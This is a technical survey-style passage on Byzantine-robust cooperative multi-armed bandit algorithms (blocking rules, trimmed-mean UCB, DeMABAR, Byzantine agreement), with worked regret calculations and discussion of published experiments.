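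The theorem concerns average regret, and rare events dominate that average. Agent 5 has three neighbours, so in general the opening sequence is guaranteed only a probability of at least 3⁻²⁵⁵, about 10⁻¹²², although blocks against its honest neighbours could make it more likely. The delays are so long that the average is still doubly exponential. For a run of a million rounds, the theorem has no practical content, because its lower bound on regret is at most T / log⁷ T, or 0.01 with constants omitted.

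The weakness behind the attack also matters in shorter runs. In a run of 1,000 phases, any block that starts after phase 31 lasts to the end. Phase 31 comes only about 1,000 rounds into the run, when honest agents can still easily mistake one arm for another.

### Blocking only after one's own estimate has settled

In the attack, honest agents always block a neighbour just after they have changed their minds about which arm is best. Vial and colleagues therefore added a second condition. At the end of phase j, an agent blocks the adviser from the previous phase only if

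- it has pulled the recommended arm at most κ_j times in the whole run so far, and
- its own most-pulled arm has been the same since phase θ_j.

Both thresholds change with j. The first condition is weaker than before, since a recommended arm no longer has to be the most-pulled one. The second condition stops agent 6 from blocking agent 5 in the example, because agent 6 has only just switched to arm 4.

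The proof that honest agents eventually stop blocking each other relies on neighbours advising each other in both directions. Suppose that honest agent A has favoured arm 4 since phase θ_j and now consults an honest neighbour, B. If enough phases have passed, B has already consulted A and heard about arm 4. B may have replaced arm 4 since then, but only with an arm that is nearly as good or better, because its phases are now long enough to rank its active arms fairly accurately. B therefore recommends an arm that is close to arm 4 or better, so A pulls it more than κ_j times and has no reason to block B. Once old blocks expire, the best arm spreads like a rumour, slowed only when agents happen to consult a dishonest one.

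The number of Byzantine agents in the whole network no longer appears in the leading term of the regret bound. For agent i, that term is of order (K/n + d_i) ln T / Δ, where d_i is the number of Byzantine agents among its neighbours. An agent with no Byzantine neighbours has the same leading term, including constants, as under the honest protocol. Byzantine agents elsewhere can still delay when the best arm reaches it, but they cannot increase its regret after that, because its honest neighbours recommend only that arm.

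This makes no difference on the complete network, where all three liars are neighbours of every honest agent. On the ring, the result depends on where the liars sit. If they sit next to each other, the 17 honest agents form an unbroken line. Fifteen of them have no lying neighbour, and each has a leading term of 4,420. The two at the ends have one lying neighbour each, which raises their bound to the 19,900 for exploring all nine inferior arms. If the liars do not all sit together, they split the honest agents into separate stretches and the theorem no longer applies. Agents in a stretch where nobody starts with the 0.6 arm could then hear about it only from a liar. Three liars placed at random all sit together less than 2% of the time.

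Under the settings for which the theorem holds, agents are extremely slow to block advisers. Vial and colleagues suggest κ_j = j^(1/3)/(K²S), which in the example does not reach one pull until phase one million, at round 10¹². Until then, the protocol would be the same as the one without blocking. In their simulations they used κ_j = j^1.5 and θ_j = j − log j instead. With these values, an agent at phase 1,000 would block an adviser if the agent had pulled the recommended arm at most 31,600 times and had kept the same favourite for about seven phases.

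### Experiments with both rules

Vial and colleagues tested the two rules on random networks of 25 honest and 10 Byzantine agents, in which each link existed with probability p. There were 100 arms, with means of 0.95 for the best, 0.85 for the second best and random values below that for the rest. Each honest agent had four sticky arms. The Byzantine agents recommended either a random inferior arm (the "naive" strategy) or, of the inferior arms the recipient did not currently have, the one it had pulled least (the "smart" strategy). The smart strategy is more harmful because UCB pulls a neglected arm heavily at first, and the recipient may drop a better arm to make room for it. Vial and colleagues ran 100 trials for each strategy and value of p, and compared both rules with agents that never block and agents that never communicate.

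| Link probability p | Lying neighbours per honest agent, on average | Original rule | Refined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | lowest regret of the four | second lowest |
| 1/2 | 5 | can be worse than never blocking | lowest on average |
| 1/4 | 2.5 | can be worse than never communicating | lowest on average |

At p = 1, the original rule's advantage against the smart strategy was within the random variation between trials. As p fell, the refined rule improved because honest agents had fewer lying neighbours. The original rule got worse and varied much more between trials, which is consistent with some runs getting stuck when honest agents block each other. In another test at p = 1/2, liars recommended the second-best arm whenever an agent did not have the best one, which made them harder to identify. The refined rule then had less than half the regret of the original. Tests on MovieLens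 film ratings gave a similar ranking.

These results are better evidence for the refined rule than either theorem, but they come from a favourable problem. Unlike the running example, it has a lot of exploration to share, with 100 arms and 25 honest agents, and most of its inferior arms are easy to recognise.

### Does blocking beat learning alone?

Zhu and colleagues object that blocking has worse guarantees than running UCB1 alone. If every agent explores all the arms, each inferior arm contributes 4α ln T / Δ, with α greater than 2, to the bounds in both papers by Vial and colleagues, compared with 8 ln T / Δ under UCB1. The arithmetic is correct, and the difference can be larger than Zhu and colleagues suggest. With β = η = 2 (β sets the phase lengths) and the other settings suggested in the 2022 paper, α must exceed 3.75, so the factor is more than 15 instead of 8.

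This objection does not hold in general, because the protocol saves regret by sparing each agent most of the arms. An agent that explores all of them anyway has little reason to ask for advice. When the arms greatly outnumber the liars, the saving outweighs the larger constant. With 100 arms, 99 of them inferior by the same gap, 17 honest agents and three liars, the bound covers 22 inferior arms at 16 ln T / Δ each, or 352 ln T / Δ in total, against 792 ln T / Δ for UCB1 on all 99. The objection does hold in the running example, where the bound reverts to all nine inferior arms. With α = 4, its leading term is 19,900, twice the 9,950 for an agent that ignores everyone.

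Zhu and colleagues also object that the honest agents must form a connected network. The ring shows that this is a real restriction. It arises because an agent that explores only a few arms depends on others to tell it about the rest. Their own method, which filters numerical reports, avoids the requirement by having every agent explore every arm. Hu and colleagues point out that its guaranteed improvement over learning alone is only a constant factor. They also say that Vial and colleagues limit Byzantine influence by dividing the arms among agents, but the division gives no protection without blocking, since a single liar can undo it.

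Even honest advice can be bad. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Heterogeneous Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023), groups of agents face different bandit problems and may not know who shares theirs, so an honest adviser may recommend an arm that is best only for itself. The paper proves that, under a mild assumption, every agent still finds its own best arm. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) studies strategic agents, which pursue their own interests. Such an agent might leave the exploring to others, which would be a problem for sticky sets because the best arm might be assigned only to that agent.

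## Discarding extreme reports: the trimmed-mean UCB algorithm

To pool their data, agents have to send numbers rather than only recommendations, and each agent then needs a defence against false numbers. In Resilient Decentralized UCB, an algorithm by Zhu and colleagues, every agent discards the highest and lowest reports it receives and averages the rest with its own results. In the running example, the best regret the algorithm can guarantee each honest agent is about 2,700, compared with 9,950 for an agent working alone.

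*Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (Dubey and Pentland, 2020) presented an earlier decentralised UCB algorithm that also tolerated false numbers, but it assumed that dishonest agents corrupt their messages according to a fixed random model. Zhu and colleagues allow fully Byzantine agents.

### Why trimming does not rescue running consensus

In running consensus, each agent builds its new estimate from its neighbours' previous estimates. Zhu and colleagues show that adding trimming to this method fails even with four agents, all linked to one another. In their example, an arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and one dishonest agent reports an estimate of 1/3 in every round. Each honest agent receives three reports, discards the highest and the lowest, and averages the remaining one with its own estimate. It then adds the latest change in its own average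 reward.

After one pull, each honest agent's estimate is either 0 or 1. If an agent's two honest neighbours report different numbers, which happens half the time, the algorithm keeps the liar's 1/3 because it is the middle value. If they both report 0 or both report 1, it keeps that number. The report it keeps therefore averages 5/12, and the agent's new estimate averages (1/2 + 5/12)/2 = 11/24, which is 1/24 too low.

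More data does not correct this error. The changes in an agent's own average reward are zero on average, so they don't push the estimate back up, and the honest neighbours' next reports contain the same error. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected estimate never again exceeds 11/24. It probably keeps falling, because once all the honest estimates are above 1/3, an agent discards the lie and the higher of its two honest neighbours' estimates. It keeps the lower one, so each round starts from a slightly lower figure than the last.

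A lasting error of this kind can make an inferior arm look best for the rest of the run. Zhu and colleagues added trimming to two running-consensus algorithms, one by Landgren and colleagues, and simulated ten fully connected agents with a single liar. Regret grew linearly in both cases.

### The algorithm

The solution is for agents to report only the averages of their own rewards. An estimate that contains a lie then never enters anyone's next estimate. Each agent begins by pulling every arm once. In each later round, it does the following for every arm:

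1. It sends its neighbours its own pull count and average reward.
2. It ignores neighbours that report too few pulls.
3. It discards the f highest and f lowest of the remaining averages, where f is the largest number of liars it could have as neighbours.
4. It averages the reports that survive with its own average reward.
5. It adds an uncertainty bonus.

The agent then pulls the arm with the highest total.

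In step 2, the consistency filter, an agent that has pulled an arm n times ignores any neighbour that reports fewer than n/κ pulls of that arm, where 1 ≤ κ < 2. This protects the estimate from honest neighbours with too little data, but does little against liars, who can claim as many pulls as they like.

Step 3 is the trimmed mean. If 2f or fewer neighbours remain after step 2, the agent uses only its own average.

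The bonus is √(2g ln t / n), which is the UCB1 bonus multiplied by √g. If b reports survive both filters,

g = κ/4 + κ/(4(b + 1)) + 1/(b + 1)².

If none survive, g is 1 and the agent behaves exactly as it would under UCB1.

### One round with seven neighbours

Suppose an arm has a true mean reward of 0.5, and agent A has pulled it 600 times with an average reward of 0.51. A has seven neighbours, one of which, H, is a liar. A uses f = 1 and κ = 1.5, so it ignores any neighbour that reports fewer than 400 pulls.

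| Neighbour | Pulls reported | Average reported | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 620 | 0.49 | keep |
| C | 580 | 0.52 | keep |
| D | 450 | 0.47 | discard as the lowest |
| E | 300 | 0.55 | ignore because of too few pulls |
| F | 700 | 0.50 | keep |
| G | 600 | 0.48 | keep |
| H (liar) | 900 | 0.90 | discard as the highest |

The four remaining reports and A's own average give an estimate of 0.500, while a plain average of all eight numbers would give 0.553. With b = 4, g is 0.49, so A's bonus is 70% of what it would be under UCB1.

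A less conspicuous lie would gain H very little. A's estimate is 0.500 if H reports 0.52 or more, 0.490 if H reports 0.47 or less, and somewhere between 0.490 and 0.500 otherwise.

Now suppose G is a liar too and also reports 0.90. If A still assumes at most one liar, it discards only one of the two false reports, and its estimate rises to 0.584. With f = 2, it discards both false reports along with those of B and D. The estimate is then 0.510, and g rises to 0.61 because only the reports of C and F remain.

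### Why a surviving lie does limited harm

A lie can survive trimming only if it falls between two honest reports. Suppose an agent has at most f lying neighbours and one lie survives. Then at most f − 1 of the f highest reports, which the agent discards, are lies, so at least one is honest. The same is true of the f lowest. If several lies survive, each can be matched with its own pair of honest reports, one above it and one below.

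The agent could therefore replace each surviving lie with a weighted average of two honest reports and get the same estimate. If H reports 0.50 in the example, the lie equals 40% of D's 0.47 plus 60% of C's 0.52. The consistency filter ensures that those honest reports are each based on at least n/κ pulls. As the agents gather more data, honest averages approach the true mean, which narrows the range in which a lie can survive.

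As with other defences that discard outlying reports, this works only if the arm has the same mean reward for every honest agent.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Zhu and colleagues prove that each honest agent's expected regret is at most

Σ [8 g_max ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ],

where g_max is the largest value that g takes for that arm during the run. Apart from g_max, this is the bound for UCB1. With one surviving report, g is 3κ/8 + 1/4, which is less than 1 because κ is less than 2, and further reports reduce it. An agent's bound is therefore never worse than if it had learned alone, whatever the shape of the network. Zhu and colleagues made clear in the 2024 journal version that the comparison is between upper bounds, so an agent's actual regret could still be higher than it would have been alone.

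The proof in the 2023 preprint has a gap because it treats the neighbours' pull counts as if they were fixed in advance. The original proof for coop-UCB has the same kind of gap. A slightly wider bonus would probably repair the preprint's proof too, but an agent with few surviving reports might then have a slightly worse bound than under UCB1.

The honest agents' combined bound is strictly smaller than that of separate learners if every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours. To see why, consider the honest agent with the fewest pulls of a given arm. Its honest neighbours all have at least as many pulls, so they pass its consistency filter. The filter therefore removes at most f neighbours, all of them liars, and leaves at least 2f + 1. Trimming removes 2f of these, so at least one report survives and g is below 1.

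In the running example, f is 3, so the condition requires ten neighbours. Agents on the complete network have 19, but those on the ring have only two, which is too few even for f = 1, where four are required. On the ring, trimming would discard every report, so each agent would run UCB1 alone and gain nothing from the messages.

The size of the group's gain is less certain. The agent with the fewest pulls may change from round to round, and any agent may have g = 1 at some point late in the run, which makes its g_max 1. The preprint's proof avoids this problem by replacing the sum of the agents' maxima with the maximum of the sum, which can be smaller. Without this step, the strict inequality still holds because some agent has g below 1 in the last round, but the guaranteed gain could be negligible.

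The preprint also contains a lower bound with a surplus logarithm. It states that R/ln T, where R is an honest agent's regret, is eventually at least of order

ln T / max(d − 2f + 1, 1),

where d is the agent's number of neighbours. Regret would then have to grow as (ln T)², which contradicts the upper bound. The proof itself establishes this order only for R, and the journal version accordingly prints 1 instead of ln T in the numerator. Hu and colleagues also restate the result with a single logarithm.

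Even the corrected result is not a lower bound for all protocols, because its proof counts only the reports left after trimming and assumes that an agent learns nothing from the discarded ones. In the example, d − 2f + 1 is 14, which would reduce the Lai and Robbins optimum of 610 to about 44 per agent, but the algorithm's own guarantee is far from that figure.

### At most a fourfold improvement

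As the number of surviving reports grows, the last two terms of g go to zero and g approaches κ/4. Since κ is at least 1, g always exceeds 1/4. The leading term of the regret bound therefore never falls below a quarter of UCB1's, even with thousands of honest neighbours.

On the complete network of the example, at most 13 of an agent's 19 reports survive trimming. The best possible guarantees are then:

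| κ | How far a neighbour's pull count may lag | g | Regret bound per honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not at all | 0.27 | 2,720 |
| 1.3 | 23% | 0.35 | 3,520 |
| just under 2 | 50% | 0.54 | 5,380 |
| Agent alone | – | 1 | 9,950 |

The first row, with κ = 1, is hard to achieve because two agents can use each other's reports only if they have pulled the arm equally often. All 17 honest agents would therefore need identical pull counts throughout the run. In that ideal case, their group bound would be 46,200, compared with 169,000 if each learned alone and 12,000 if they pooled their own reports perfectly.

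This limit does not apply when all agents are honest. *Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits Can Outperform Centralized Upper Confidence Bound Algorithms* (Zhu, Mulle and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound that falls in proportion to the number of neighbours. Its algorithm uses running consensus, so a liar could defeat it as in the four-agent example.

Trimming does not cause the limit either. The proof measures the random error left in an estimate by summing the squares of the weights that honest averages carry in it. The κ/4 comes from squaring a weight of one half, which the proof allows a single neighbour's average to carry. That case cannot occur, because an honest report that survives trimming has a weight of exactly 1/(b + 1), and one that stands in for a surviving false report has at most that weight. The sum of squares is therefore at most about κ/(b + 1), or 0.07 instead of 0.27 in the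 example with κ = 1.

A value of g close to 0.07 would reduce the bound to roughly 700 per agent. In practice g would have to be somewhat larger, because liars can influence the weights by choosing their lies after seeing the honest reports. The algorithm would also have to use the smaller g in its bonus, since the bonus determines how much agents explore. Hu and colleagues limit the weights in this tighter way in their proof for DeMABAR, whose guaranteed gain does grow with the number of neighbours.

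Agents again send two numbers per arm in every round, so communication is as heavy as under DDUCB, at 20 million broadcasts over the run. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents could contact only some of their neighbours, or communicate only at fixed intervals and keep pulling the same arm in between, which would increase the constant in the regret bound.

### Experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested the algorithm on four arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and means of 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3. The liars reported 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which made the second arm look best. They also copied an honest agent's pull counts to get past the consistency filter. Each one-way link existed with probability q. The results are averages over 50 runs of 10,000 rounds each.

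With five agents, one liar and q = 0.8, every honest agent had lower regret than under UCB1 alone at every κ tested. With five agents, the 3f + 1 condition requires a complete network, so the algorithm can help even when the condition fails. Regret neither rose nor fell steadily with κ, so users have to tune κ by trial.

In experiments on networks of ten agents with two liars, regret fell as the link probability q increased when the network stayed fixed during a run. When the network changed every round, the algorithm sometimes did worse than UCB1 alone, and more links did not consistently help. The proved bound on group regret is better than for separate learners if there is any chance in each round that all agents have at least 3f + 1 neighbours. However, unless this is certain, the proved gain is only a constant that does not grow with the length of the run. With q = 0.8, all ten agents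 have the required seven neighbours in only about 5% of rounds.

The changing bonus may be part of the explanation. If many reports survive for the best arm but none for an inferior one, the best arm gets a narrow bonus and the inferior arm a full one, so the agent may pull the inferior arm when UCB1 would not. Another test supports the view that a reliable minimum of neighbours matters. Zhu and colleagues compared two kinds of changing network, one that guaranteed every agent four neighbours and one that left the number to chance. In both, agents had 4.5 neighbours on average and at most one lying neighbour each, but the results differed markedly.

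The journal version adds tests with up to 20 agents. Regret fell as the network grew and rose with the number of liars. It was well below the theoretical bound, as is usual for UCB1.

In a harder test, ten advertising firms chose among 20 advertisements. Some firms lied and knew all the honest reports. They sent the second-lowest average that a neighbour would receive for the best advertisement, and the second-highest for the others, so that their lies would survive trimming and do the most damage. Regret was almost the same as with liars who added random errors. Zhu and colleagues also tried a bonus about a third as wide, which reduced regret considerably but has no proved bound.

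Trimming gives no protection when honest agents observe false rewards, because their averages are then wrong and no agent has reliable reports to use. Hu and colleagues tested the algorithm against an adversary with a limited budget who altered every agent's rewards, and found that regret grew almost linearly.

### Choosing f

Every honest agent must know an upper limit on how many of its neighbours lie. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, studied what happens when this limit is wrong. A trimmed mean can be wrong by any amount if the server assumes too few liars, while the guarantee weakens gradually if it assumes too many. With n reports, f actual liars and an assumed number f̂, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee grows in proportion to f̂/(n − f − f̂).

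Bandit rewards between 0 and 1 limit the damage, because agents can reject any report outside that range. Suppose that the three liars in the running example report 0 for the best arm and 1 for all the others. After enough pulls, an honest agent with 19 neighbours has these estimates:

| Assumed number of liars | Estimate for the 0.6 arm | Estimate for a 0.5 arm | Best possible regret bound (κ = 1) |
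|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.575 | none |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.556 | none |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.531 | none |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 2,720 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 2,960 |
| 9 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 6,220 |
| 10 or more | 0.600 | 0.500 | 9,950 |

An agent that assumes two liars still ranks the arms correctly here, although the theorem no longer applies, but an agent that assumes only one prefers an inferior arm and loses about 100,000 over the run. Overestimating the number of liars does much less harm. Doubling f from 3 to 6 raises the best possible bound by less than a tenth, and an agent that assumes ten or more liars learns alone.

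Discarding a fixed number of reports also works better than discarding a fixed percentage if neighbours come and go. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that robustness depends on the share of liars among the participants active in a given round, which may be much higher than their share overall. If only eight of an agent's 19 neighbours are active and three of them are liars, the share of liars rises from 16% to 38%. An agent that always discards three reports from each end is still safe, though only two reports are left. An agent that discards 16% from each end would discard only one report from the top and could keep two of the lies.

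## Reporting only at the end of an epoch: the DeMABAR algorithm

DeMABAR (Decentralized Multi-Agent Bandit Algorithm with Robustness), by Hu and colleagues, addresses three weaknesses of Zhu and colleagues' trimmed-mean algorithm: constant broadcasting, a gain of at most fourfold and no defence against corrupted rewards. Its agents report only at the end of long blocks of rounds called epochs, so the 20 agents in the running example send 80 broadcasts instead of 20 million. Its regret bound falls in proportion to the number of neighbours. But the constants are so large that, in the example, the agents would choose arms at random for almost the whole run.

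### Never eliminating an arm

A small amount of corruption can ruin an algorithm that drops arms permanently, because the adversary only has to make the best arm look bad until the learner drops it. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) avoids this with BARBAR, an algorithm for a single learner. Each epoch is roughly four times as long as the previous one. If an arm's estimated gap is Δ̂, the learner pulls it about λ/Δ̂² times in the next epoch, where λ grows slowly with the length of the run. The learner therefore pulls bad-looking arms only a few times but never drops them. At the end of each epoch, it re-estimates all the gaps using only that epoch's rewards.

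The effect of old corruption therefore fades. Suppose an adversary changes rewards by a total of C during one epoch. The false rewards distort the gap estimates, but they affect later epochs only by changing how often the learner pulls each arm, and so how precise the next estimates are. In the proof, at most an eighth of the distortion carries over from each epoch to the next. Since epochs grow fourfold, the number of extra pulls halves each time, and their total stays proportional to C.

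No algorithm can do better than that. Gupta and colleagues consider two arms, one that always gives 1 and one that always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the two rewards. Both arms' rewards then have the same distribution, so the learner can only guess which arm is better and should expect to lose about C.

### Why the epochs have fixed lengths

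BARBAR's bound contains KC instead of C because the adversary can lengthen an epoch, whose length is the sum of the pulls planned for all the arms. In Gupta and colleagues' worst case, one arm gives 1 and the others give 0 without corruption, so the learner soon spends most of each epoch on the good arm. The adversary then makes that arm give 0 throughout one epoch. All the arms now look equally good, so the next epoch becomes about K times as long as it would have been, and each bad arm gets on the order of C pulls.

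With several agents, variable epoch lengths cause a second problem. The agents' gap estimates differ slightly, so their epochs would end at different times, leaving no common time to exchange reports. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes the lengths in advance, both for a single learner and for the fully connected agents of MA-BARBAT. Each epoch is long enough to give every arm the maximum number of pulls, and any spare rounds go to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch. This design removes the factor K. DeMABAR extends it to arbitrary networks and adds a filter against false reports.

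### One epoch, step by step

Let v be the size of an agent's neighbourhood, counting the agent itself, and α the largest fraction of any neighbourhood that may be Byzantine. On the complete network of the example, v is 20 and three liars make α = 0.15. The filter keeps (1 − 2α)v reports, which is 14. With λ = 512 ln(2NT), epoch m lasts

λK · 4^(m−1) / ((1 − 2α)v)

rounds, rounded up. (On irregular networks, this formula uses the smallest neighbourhood anywhere in the network.) The published pseudocode has 2^(m−1) in place of 4^(m−1), but the proofs use the longer epochs, and the shorter ones would have no room for the pulls that the algorithm prescribes.

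In each epoch, an agent

1. takes its gap estimate Δ̂ for every arm from the previous epoch, or sets it to 1 in the first,
2. allows each arm λ/((1 − 2α)v) pulls, multiplied by 16/Δ̂² or 4^(m−1), whichever is smaller,
3. gives all the remaining rounds to the arm with the smallest estimated gap,
4. draws an arm at random in every round, in proportion to these allowances, and adds up the rewards from each arm,
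5. uses one extra round to broadcast its reward total and its allowance for each arm,
6. filters its neighbours' reports and averages the rest,
7. subtracts Δ̂/8 from each arm's average, takes the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best arm's mean, and measures the new gaps from there, with a minimum of 2^(−m).

The random draws in step 4 force the adversary to use more of its corruption budget. It must alter the rewards before it knows which arm the agent will pull. To corrupt the few pulls that a bad-looking arm receives, it therefore has to alter rewards in many rounds in which the agent pulls a different arm.

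### How the filter differs from a plain trimmed mean

For each arm, the agent first removes reports whose allowance is too small for its own needs. The pseudocode reverses this inequality, but the text and proofs make the intended direction clear. The proof shows that two honest agents' gap estimates for the same arm differ by at most a factor of four, so the numbers of pulls they require differ by at most a factor of 16. Honest agents pass the check because the 16 in step 2 makes each agent pull the arm often enough for every honest neighbour. In the trimmed-mean algorithm, honest reports often fail the check on pull counts, and an agent may be left with only its own data.

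The agent then sorts the remaining averages, including its own, and discards equal numbers from both ends until about (1 − 2α)v are left. It discards three from each end if all 20 reports pass the first check, but only two if that check has already removed two liars.

If the first check leaves too few reports, the agent restores all the reports and accepts a smaller sample. This fallback should not be needed when α is correct, but it keeps the algorithm running when an adversary has corrupted more agents than expected.

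### Two guarantees

With at most a fraction α of Byzantine agents in each neighbourhood, the regret of each honest agent is of order

1/(1 − 2α) · [ Σ ln²(NT)/(vΔ) + K ln(NT) ln(1/Δ)/(vΔ) ],

where the second term uses the smallest gap. The agents need on the order of N ln(NT) broadcasts.

If an adversary corrupting rewards can reach at most a fraction α of each neighbourhood, the regret bound doesn't depend on the budget C. The bound also covers the agents under attack, because they filter reports like the other agents. If the adversary can reach more agents, each agent's bound grows by a term of order C/((1 − 2α)v), or C/14 in the example. Summed over 20 agents, that is about 1.4C, so sharing data does not multiply the damage. However, the constant in the proof is 906, so a budget of about 1,550 is enough to raise each agent's extra term to 100,000, the most an agent can lose.

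Shi proves that a team cannot avoid a penalty proportional to C, and that it cannot learn at all from corrupted rewards alone once C is large enough relative to the total number of pulls. A limited supply of verified rewards, which the adversary cannot corrupt, would solve this. The team would need on the order of K ln(NT)/Δ² of them, or about 17,000 of the example's 20 million pulls if constants are omitted.

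DeMABAR's bound contains the factor 1/(1 − 2α) because trimming discards reports. If 14 of 20 reports remain, each agent must pull inferior arms more often to make up for the missing evidence. At α = 0.45, only two of 20 reports would remain.

The bound has a squared logarithm because the agents discard their old data after each epoch. One logarithm enters through λ and is the usual requirement for reliable estimates. The other is the number of epochs, since the agents must meet that requirement again in each one. UCB1 keeps all its data, so its bound has only one logarithm. For a fixed number of agents, ln²T eventually outgrows any reduction from dividing by v, so a lone UCB1 learner has the better bound in a long enough run. The run in the example is already long enough: with constants omitted, DeMABAR's bound is about 2,090 per agent and a lone learner's is 1,243. The group would need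 about 36 agents to match the lone learner's bound.

### A limit on what more neighbours can add

The division by v cannot continue indefinitely if the fraction of liars stays the same. The proof applies a standard concentration inequality as if the weights of the honest reports were fixed, but the filter chooses which reports to keep after seeing them. Suppose the three liars always report 0 for the best arm. The filter discards their reports and the three highest honest ones, then averages the remaining 14 of the 17 honest reports. This average is too low by about 0.3 standard errors of a single agent's report. With 200 agents and 30 liars, the error would be about the same size, although the theorem requires it to shrink.

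The lower bound of Mitra and colleagues is consistent with this, because it includes a term proportional to α that remains however many agents take part. By this reasoning, the benefit of extra neighbours should level off at around 1/α² neighbours, which is 44 in the example. The omission probably does no harm with 20 agents, because the proof's confidence intervals are far wider than the error.

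### The running example

The value of λ is 8,962, so the first epoch lasts 6,402 rounds. An arm gets less than an equal share of an epoch only if its estimated gap exceeds 8/2^m.

| Epoch | Length in rounds | Rounds completed by the end | Estimated gap needed for fewer pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,402 | 6,400 | 4 |
| 2 | 25,607 | 32,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 102,426 | 134,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 409,703 | 544,000 | 0.5 |
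| 5 | 1,638,811 | run ends first | 0.25 |

The true gap is 0.1, so every arm gets a tenth of the pulls in every epoch. Each honest agent loses about 90,000, as if it had chosen arms at random. The agents may have identified the best arm after epoch 4, but they use this information only in the single rounds set aside for broadcasting. They would start to pull the worse arms less often in epoch 7, after about ten million rounds.

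The theorem gives no useful guarantee either. The constants in its proof allow a regret of about 275,000 from one inferior arm in one epoch. A longer run would not help, since each late epoch adds to the allowed regret at least 73 times UCB1's bound for the entire run. Only a much larger group, with more than a thousand surviving reports for every late epoch, could offset this.

In their experiments, Hu and colleagues used a much smaller λ, 5 ln(4N²T), which would be 106 here. The first epoch then lasts 76 rounds, and the run contains seven complete epochs. If we ignore random errors in the gap estimates, each honest agent loses about 9,300 in the first six epochs, 11,800 in the seventh and 5,400 in the unfinished eighth.

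| Algorithm, complete network | Broadcasts | Regret per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 alone | 0 | at most 9,950 |
| Trimmed mean, ideal case | 20 million | at most 2,720 |
| DeMABAR, λ from the theorem | 80 | about 90,000 |
| DeMABAR, λ from the experiments | 140 | about 26,500 |

Reporting only at the end of an epoch does reduce communication. Each broadcast carries 20 numbers, so 80 broadcasts amount to 1,520 point-to-point messages containing about 30,000 numbers in total. But an honest agent in this example would do better to ignore these messages and run UCB1.

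### Experiments

Hu and colleagues ran 50 trials of 50,000 rounds for each test, with 10 or 20 arms. Each arm's mean was a random value between 0.1 and 0.9, and its rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which makes the arms far easier to tell apart than in the running example. DeMABAR used α = 1/3.

The first tests had ten agents who could all communicate with one another. The adversary tried to steer them towards arms with means of 0.5 or less. It attacked either all ten agents, with budgets of 1,500 to 4,000, or three of them, with budgets of 6,000 to 16,000. DeMABAR had lower regret than all five alternatives:

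- BARBAR, with each agent learning alone
- FTRL, a method for both random and adversarial rewards, again with each agent alone
- the trimmed-mean algorithm
- MA-BARBAT
- DRAA, another cooperative algorithm for corrupted rewards

On a sparser network, where MA-BARBAT and DRAA do not apply, DeMABAR again did best.

As described, the attack changes a reward to 0 whenever a good arm returns exactly 1, but normally distributed rewards almost never equal 1. Either the rewards or the attack must have differed from the description.

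In the Byzantine tests, two agents lied and no honest agent had more than one lying neighbour. The liars either reported the opposite of the truth (such as 0.1 for an arm with a mean of 0.9) and exaggerated their pull counts, or added random errors to their reports. DeMABAR had the lowest regret, but FTRL came close without any communication. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to show the benefit of cooperation. They expect a clear advantage on larger networks but did not test any.

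These experiments support the design but barely test the theorem. With ten agents, λ was 84, whereas the theorem requires about 7,070. With the larger λ, the second epoch alone would have lasted about 85,000 rounds, longer than the whole run, and DeMABAR would have chosen arms at random throughout.

### What the agents must know and agree on

Like the trimmed-mean algorithm, DeMABAR needs shared mean rewards and an upper limit, α, on the fraction of Byzantine agents, although its abstract describes that fraction as unknown. If α is too low, DeMABAR loses its guarantee against Byzantine agents, but corrupted rewards still add only the term in C to the bound.

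To keep their epochs in step, the agents need a common clock and must agree beforehand on N, T, K, α and the size of the smallest neighbourhood in the network. Reporting so rarely also makes each message more important. If an honest agent's broadcast at the end of epoch 4 goes missing, its neighbours lose the results of 409,703 rounds.

When only the rewards are corrupt, agents on a sparse network can safely relay reports over several links. On the ring, ten rounds of relaying at the end of each epoch would let every agent hear from all 20, and would take 800 broadcasts in the example. But a Byzantine agent could rewrite whatever it relays, so in that setting Hu and colleagues limit agents to reports from their immediate neighbours. A neighbourhood on the ring then has three members. If one of them may be Byzantine, α is 1/3 and (1 − 2α)v is 1, so the agent gains nothing from its neighbours.

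Agents can check relayed messages if enough separate routes exist. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, study agents who learn the long-term value of actions while an attacker alters messages on up to F links in each round of communication. An agent accepts a value from two links away only if at least 3F + 1 copies agree. With enough routes, all agents learn the exact optimum for the group, even though each observes different costs. But this result assumes that all agents are honest and only the links are attacked. The method also would not help on the ring, because agents two links apart share only one neighbour, and guarding against even one bad link takes four matching copies.

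## How a committee of validators reaches agreement

Under the trimmed-mean algorithm and DeMABAR, each agent ends up with its own estimate, partly because dishonest agents can send different numbers to different neighbours. A committee of validators can instead produce one estimate for everyone. Validators are agents that check and combine the others' reports in place of a server. Because some validators may lie, they need Byzantine agreement to settle on one result.

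### The Byzantine generals problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals camped around an enemy city who must settle on a common plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. They reduced the problem to one general, the commander, sending an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

- All honest lieutenants use the same order.
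- If the commander is honest, they use the order it sent.

A committee can use any such solution to combine reports. Each member acts in turn as the commander for its own report. All honest members then hold the same list of reports, so they get the same result if they apply the same rule to it, such as taking the median.

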